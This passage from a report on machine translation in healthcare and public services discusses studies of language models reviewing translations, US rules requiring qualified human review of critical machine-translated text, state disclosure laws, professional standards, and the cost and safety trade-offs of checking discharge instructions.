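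When asked what kind of feedback they wanted, the physicians most often chose a simple indication of whether the translation was correct, an explanation of where the errors were, and error categories that make sense in medicine. A plain "correct" is the riskiest of these because the doctor may stop reading when she sees it. If a passage is marked, she can at least ask a bilingual colleague about it.

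### A second model as reviewer

Kim and Kim tested whether language models could do the post-editing themselves, and whether they did it better when given the whole document. Three professional translators ranked five Korean versions of 886 English segments. GPT-4o-mini produced two of the versions by revising a machine draft, once given only the segment and once given the full source document and its draft translation.

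| Version | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini's revision, with the whole document | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini's revision, with the segment only | 2.39 |
| Human post-edited version | 2.58 |
| Human translation | 3.32 |
| Machine draft | 4.49 |

(The paper's text calls the last item "Human Translation", apparently by mistake.) By the researchers' test, differences of less than 0.19 could be due to chance, so using the whole document brought no reliable improvement. But it multiplied the number of tokens by about 55 and the cost by about 44.

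The translators evidently liked GPT-4o-mini's revisions at least as much as the human ones, but the human editors had probably started from a different text. When the researchers compared wording, GPT-4o-mini's segment-only revisions had a BLEU score of 75 against the machine draft, while the draft scored only 27 against the human post-edited version, hardly more than the 26 it scored against the independent human translation. If the starting texts did differ, the study compared finished translations and did not test who was better at repairing the same errors.

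A rank also doesn't show how many critical errors remain. A version can win most comparisons because it reads well and still contain a sentence that would harm someone. Kim, Park and Kim's later English–Korean study found that models can match people on average and still be weaker on sentences that refer far back in a document.

More context sometimes added errors. In an example from Kim and Kim, a model given the full document expanded the heading "A final push for female equality" into two sentences about the World Bank's plans, taken from elsewhere in the article. COMET gave outputs of this kind fairly high scores, around 0.78. GPT-4o-mini tended to edit too little. It changed less as documents grew longer and often returned the draft unchanged, leaving any errors in place.

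Burkert and colleagues found a similar leniency when they asked models whether single sentences were grammatical. Linguists in 30 languages wrote sentences that tested difficult points of grammar, such as the right case ending for "to Thailand" in Finnish. Half of the sentences contained an error. The best model's answers had a correlation of only 0.36 with the correct ones, roughly equivalent to 68% accuracy, and most models were close to guessing. When they were wrong, it was usually because they accepted a sentence with an error. The linguists had kept only sentences that at least two of five test models got wrong, so the results don't show how often models fail on ordinary text. Grammar errors also differ from contextual ones. But this tendency to accept errors is a bad sign for using models as reviewers, because users will assume that text is correct if the reviewer flags nothing.

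OKA is now testing prompts that have a second model compare the source with the translation and list possible discrepancies. Zimmerman says that AI checking AI is not reliable by itself and treats the step as an addition to human review. How much it adds depends on whether the model finds errors that the human reviewer missed. If the reviewer misses 10 of the 50 critical errors and the model catches half of those, 5 remain. If the model catches 80% of the errors in a general test but here finds only errors that the reviewer also caught, all 10 remain.

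The second outcome is a risk with contextual errors, because a smooth, plausible sentence can mislead both reviewers. A model trained on much the same text as the translation system may also share its bias toward the usual sense of "hold". An office could measure the benefit by collecting translations whose errors its reviewers had missed, mixing them with correct ones, and counting how many of each the model flags.

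## What rules and standards require, and what organisations do

US law requires a qualified translator to check much of the machine translation that hospitals give to patients, but it sets no limit on how many errors the translator may miss. Other rules and professional standards in this field specify who must check a text or what notice must accompany it, but they set no such limit either. An organisation can therefore comply without knowing how many critical errors its checks miss.

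### The US health rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. One regulation under it, 45 CFR 92.201, concerns patients with limited English. According to eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, hospitals and other covered organisations must provide free language help that is "accurate and timely", and must use a qualified translator when a patient is entitled to a written translation. If they use machine translation, a qualified human translator must review it when any one of these conditions applies:

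- the text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care
- accuracy is essential
- the source text contains complex, non-literal or technical language

A discharge note that begins "Hold lisinopril until seen by PCP" meets all three conditions. (Lisinopril is a blood pressure drug, and PCP means primary care provider.) A cafeteria menu probably meets none of them, unless it lists allergens. The language condition is the hardest to apply because someone has to notice that the wording is technical, and "hold" looks like an ordinary word.

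The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) justified the review duty with research that predates the language models that now do well in Spanish. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* reports that HHS had found error rates too high for actual use in every study it reviewed before proposing the rule in 2022. The later Seattle results for Vietnamese, Chinese and Somali support its case better.

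A commenter asked HHS to require translators to check every machine translation, according to the National Law Review, a legal news site. HHS declined to do so in its final rule of May 2024, and also declined to require hospitals to disclose their use of machine translation to patients.

HHS's *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter to covered organisations, adds an exception for emergencies. An ambulance worker with no other language help available may use machine translation while someone looks for an interpreter. A qualified translator must then check the translation as soon as practicable. This check requires a saved copy of the translation, which nobody kept in the Kansas traffic stop. The regulation's emergency exceptions cover only untrained people who interpret, so the exception for machine translation depends on the letter, which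 does not bind the public.

The regulation also doesn't state when the review has to happen. *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* describes a duty to review all machine translations "before reaching patients". That is too broad, because the duty depends on the three conditions. But HHS probably does understand the rule to require review before a translation reaches patients, since an exception for later review in emergencies would otherwise be unnecessary.

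One sentence in the HHS letter could mislead hospitals because it uses "or" to join the circumstances in which no review is needed. Read literally, this would exempt a plainly worded text even if a patient's insurance depended on it. Under the regulation, a text is exempt only if none of the three conditions for review applies. HHS adds that hospitals should warn patients that an unreviewed translation may contain errors.

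### The health rule's status in late 2026

The review duty still appears to be in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down only the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain in force, and HHS announced in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against national-origin discrimination.

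The Center for Reproductive Rights, an advocacy group, reports that the government's 2026 regulatory agenda includes a new proposed rule on Section 1557. The group expects the rule to deal with sex discrimination, but HHS had not published the text when the group wrote.

### California and Texas

State laws mostly deal with disclosure. According to The National Law Review, California's AB 3030 requires a disclaimer on AI-generated communications that no human has reviewed, but does not require human review. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act requires disclosure when a provider uses AI in connection with health services or treatment. Both laws are in force.

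Another California bill, AB 1242, would go further by excluding AI without human review from the legal definitions of "qualified interpreter", "qualified translator" and "translation", so a hospital could not count unreviewed output as a translation. The bill was pending in the state Senate when The National Law Review described it, and its status may have changed since.

### Courts, asylum offices and other agencies

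The health rule does not cover courts or immigration offices. State courts and many local agencies have had duties towards people with limited English under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Federal agencies followed a separate executive order from 2000, which President Trump revoked in March 2025 in the order that made English the official language. The Justice Department then issued new guidance on language access. *Trump Administration’s Attempts to Dismantle Language Access Do Not Erase Civil Rights* (2025), a commentary by the National Immigration Law Center, argues that the underlying civil rights law still applies.

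In December 2025 the Justice Department made that law harder to use by removing the parts of its Title VI regulations that prohibited practices with a discriminatory effect (Federal Register, 2025). If a court published its forms only in English, for example, people who can't read English would be worse off even though the court treated everyone alike. The department could previously act on that effect alone, but now it would need evidence that the court meant to discriminate.

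HHS made the same change to its own Title VI regulations in July 2026. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, notes that individuals have been unable to sue under Title VI over effects alone since a 2001 Supreme Court decision. It concludes that people with such claims now effectively have no recourse under Title VI. The change does not extend to Section 1557, so the hospital rule on machine translation is unchanged.

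The official-language order is also affecting public programmes. KPBS's *Proposed changes to Head Start include English-only instruction* (2026) reports on a plan to end bilingual teaching in Head Start, the federal preschool programme for low-income families. Staff would still have to communicate with parents in other languages, but only if this is necessary and possible. A school could meet this requirement by machine-translating a letter about a child's medicine, and nothing in the reported proposal requires anyone to check the translation.

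Under 8 CFR 103.2, anyone who files a foreign-language document with US immigration authorities must attach a full English translation. The translator must certify that the translation is complete and accurate and that he or she is competent to translate. This makes a named person responsible, but a translator could sign a machine draft after one quick reading. The rule also doesn't clearly apply to someone like Carlos, who spoke Portuguese into an app to fill in an English form.

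The European Union's AI Act classifies some AI systems as high-risk, including those that help authorities examine asylum applications and those that help judges research the facts and the law. Developers will have to enable people to oversee these systems, and the Act lists automation bias as a danger overseers need to be aware of. However, it exempts systems that only prepare material for a later assessment, unless they profile people. Its preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example of such preparation. A tool that changed "I" to "we" in an asylum statement might therefore not be covered by the strictest rules, even though a judge could reject the claim because of that error.

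### Professional standards

Translation companies can also seek certification under international standards. ISO 17100 (2015) requires the translator to check the finished text and a second person to compare it with the source text. It does not cover post-editing, in which a person corrects machine output. ISO 18587 (2017) covers full post-editing, which aims for a result comparable to a human translation.

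Under both standards, a person can qualify with a degree in translation, a degree in another subject plus two years of full-time professional experience, or five years of such experience. The US health rule is less specific. HHS defines a qualified translator as someone who has demonstrated proficiency in both languages, follows professional ethics, and can translate accurately and impartially using the necessary specialist vocabulary. Bilingual employees do not qualify just by describing themselves as proficient.

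The ISO standards are voluntary unless a contract or a law makes them binding. They set requirements for people and procedures but no maximum rate of critical errors. A hospital that hires a certified company knows that someone with suitable training will handle the text, but it still has to check a sample of the translations to find out how good they are.

### What organisations do

About 28.5 million people in the United States had limited English proficiency in 2024, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026). About half of the adults among them report facing at least one language barrier in a health care setting. As the New England records showed, few may receive written instructions in their own language.

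*Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* describes how hospitals usually produce a translation. A staff member requests it, and a translator writes it from scratch or from a template, often inside the patient's electronic record. In some hospitals, a second translator then reviews it. Other hospitals instead send the text to an outside company, which can take longer and gives the hospital less control.

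It is much less clear how often a qualified translator reviews machine output in practice. Unofficial translations leave no record, and a survey would depend on clinicians admitting to something that may break the rule. The physicians who told Mehandru and colleagues that they used Google Translate had volunteered for a study of machine translation, so they may not be typical.

Most of the cost of review is people's time. *Introduction to translation technology*, a US government guide for federal agencies, describes machine translation as cheap and quick but warns of extra costs for post-editing. Suppose a translator costs $40 an hour and can review 25 discharge instructions in an eight-hour shift. Each review then takes about 19 minutes and costs $12.80.

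The software can also be expensive if a hospital runs its own. *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* prices the rental of one processor able to run a large model at $4.74 an hour, as of May 2025. Running it all day would cost about $114. A hospital that translates ten instructions a day would pay over $11 for each, almost as much as the review in the example. The paper recommends paying per use or sharing a machine among several hospitals. Insurers do not reimburse the cost.

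Outside medicine, a pension pilot illustrates what an organisation can learn before it sends out translations. *A Two-Track Evaluation of LLM and NMT Translation for Regulated Pension Communication* (Radunovic, 2026) tested translations of Dutch pension texts into seven languages, including some spoken by groups that had responded less often to letters in Dutch. Native speakers compared GPT-4 with Microsoft's Azure Translator on six excerpts and preferred GPT-4 in every language, mainly because its tone suited an official letter better.

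Radunovic also compared nine systems with professional translations of a five-paragraph document, and checked each paragraph for missing content and damaged formatting. The risk of these faults was greatest in Arabic and Ukrainian. A language model's judgments of which translation was better usually matched those of the native speakers, but its scores for good and bad translations were similar, so he recommends using it only as a rough signal. Because the test covered so few texts, the ranking of systems may not hold for other letters, but any agency could copy the method.

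### One discharge instruction from start to finish

Suppose a man is going home after a kidney injury with this note: "Hold lisinopril until seen by PCP. Tylenol 500 mg q6h prn, no NSAIDs." The second sentence means he may take 500 mg of acetaminophen every six hours if he has pain, but should avoid ibuprofen and similar painkillers. The table follows the note through eight steps.

| Step | What the hospital does | Status |
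|---|---|---|
| Judge the stakes | Decides that a wrong drug instruction could injure him, so a translator must review the text | Required by the health rule |
| Rewrite ambiguous wording | "Stop taking lisinopril. Do not start it again until Dr. Lee tells you to." | Recommended; tested mainly for readability |
| Supply setting, reader and glossary | Adds that this is a hospital instruction for one man, in formal Spanish, that Dr. Lee is a woman, and that drug names should also appear in English | Recommended; tested in part, on other kinds of text |
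| Translate | *Deje de tomar lisinopril. No vuelva a tomarlo hasta que la doctora Lee se lo indique.* | Tested, with good results in Spanish |
| Check numbers, negation and drug names | Compares "500 mg", "every 6 hours", each "do not" and each drug in the two texts | Recommended; little tested |
| Review | A qualified translator compares the Spanish with the English | Required by the health rule; some tests support it |
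| Label | States how the hospital made the translation and whom to call with questions | Disclosure required in Texas, and in California if no human has reviewed the text; otherwise recommended |
| Log | Keeps both English versions, the system's name and version, its output and the corrections | Recommended |

Rewriting a note before translation can introduce errors. "Until seen by PCP" ends the pause at an appointment, while the new sentence ends it when the doctor gives permission. The new version is probably what the clinician meant, but only the clinician can confirm it. *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* suggests that a language model could tidy messy notes before translating them. If the model misread "hold" as "keep taking" while tidying, even an accurate Spanish translation of the new note would contain the wrong instruction. The clinician should therefore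 approve the rewritten note, and the translator should see the original as well.

Some evidence supports simplification. Briva-Iglesias describes a 2024 study by Zaretsky and colleagues in which AI made discharge texts much easier to read, though the researchers wanted better accuracy and a check by clinicians. It is better to simplify the English before translation, because HHS expects a qualified translator to add nothing and leave nothing out.

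The hospital's staff directory shows that Dr. Lee is a woman, so someone can add this fact in a few seconds and the Spanish translation can correctly use *la doctora*.

Comparing only the numbers would miss some dangerous errors. If "500 mg every 6 hours" became "500 mg 6 times a day", both texts would contain 500 and 6, but the daily maximum would rise from 2,000 to 3,000 mg. Counting negative words can also raise false alarms, since "avoid ibuprofen" and "do not take ibuprofen" mean the same thing. The software should therefore compare whole instructions, and the translator should confirm the result.

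The best evidence on human review comes from work by Brewster and colleagues that Briva-Iglesias summarises. Translations that a person had post-edited were as good as professional translations or better, and took much less time than fully manual work. To keep reviewers alert, *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* proposes occasionally asking them to justify leaving a sentence unchanged. Reviewers could learn to click past these prompts, as doctors can with warnings about drug interactions.

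A label warning that the text may contain errors doesn't show the patient which instruction to doubt. A phone number answered in Spanish would help him more. The log can help later patients by showing whether reviewers keep correcting the same abbreviation or drug name. The paper also recommends tracking how long translations take, whether patients understand them and how many patients return to hospital.

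### The dispute over compulsory review

The main argument for compulsory review is that patients usually can't check the translation themselves, and a hospital under pressure to save money may skip the check if nobody outside would notice. Briva-Iglesias concludes that AI can make multilingual documents safer and faster to produce, but that the evidence does not yet justify removing expert oversight. *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* calls for hospitals to use these systems more, but also to keep human review.

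The main argument against a strict rule is that patients go home before the review is finished. Radunovic notes that the risk of a harmful error has to be weighed against the risk of not translating at all. A strict rule can also push clinicians towards unofficial tools, where nobody reviews the text or keeps a copy. And it treats a Spanish translation by a well-tested system the same as a Somali one by an untested system.

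Part of the disagreement comes from comparing review with instant translation instead of with a translator's usual work. Suppose a hospital sends home 60 patients a day who need translations, and its two translators can together write 20 from scratch or review 50 machine drafts. Reviewing drafts would serve 50 patients in time, 30 more than if the translators worked from scratch, and the dispute would be only about how to serve the other ten.

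For those ten, the language and the stakes should matter. An unreviewed Spanish page about wound care, with a warning, is probably better than nothing. For a Somali patient whose drug dose has changed, going through the English instructions with an interpreter by phone would be much safer than an unreviewed translation. The health rule already requires hospitals to offer a qualified interpreter when a patient needs one.

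A hospital could also hand over the draft at once and send a reviewed version the next day. This would suit text with less urgent consequences, but the man with the kidney injury might take a harmful dose that evening. Reviewing later is also legally doubtful when one of the three conditions applies, because HHS described it as an exception for emergencies, and a busy ward is probably not an emergency.

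The value of review also depends on how common critical errors are. Suppose each review costs $12.80, as in the earlier example, and reviewers catch 80% of critical errors. If one translation in 20 contains such an error, the hospital spends $320 for each error caught. If only one in 1,000 does, it spends $16,000 for each, and the money might do more good if spent on interpreters. *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* proposes revising the rules under Section 1557 to state acceptable error rates and the conditions under which machine translations may be issued without review. Regulators could set these limits for each language if hospitals logged reviewers' corrections and had a second translator check a sample of reviewed translations for missed errors.
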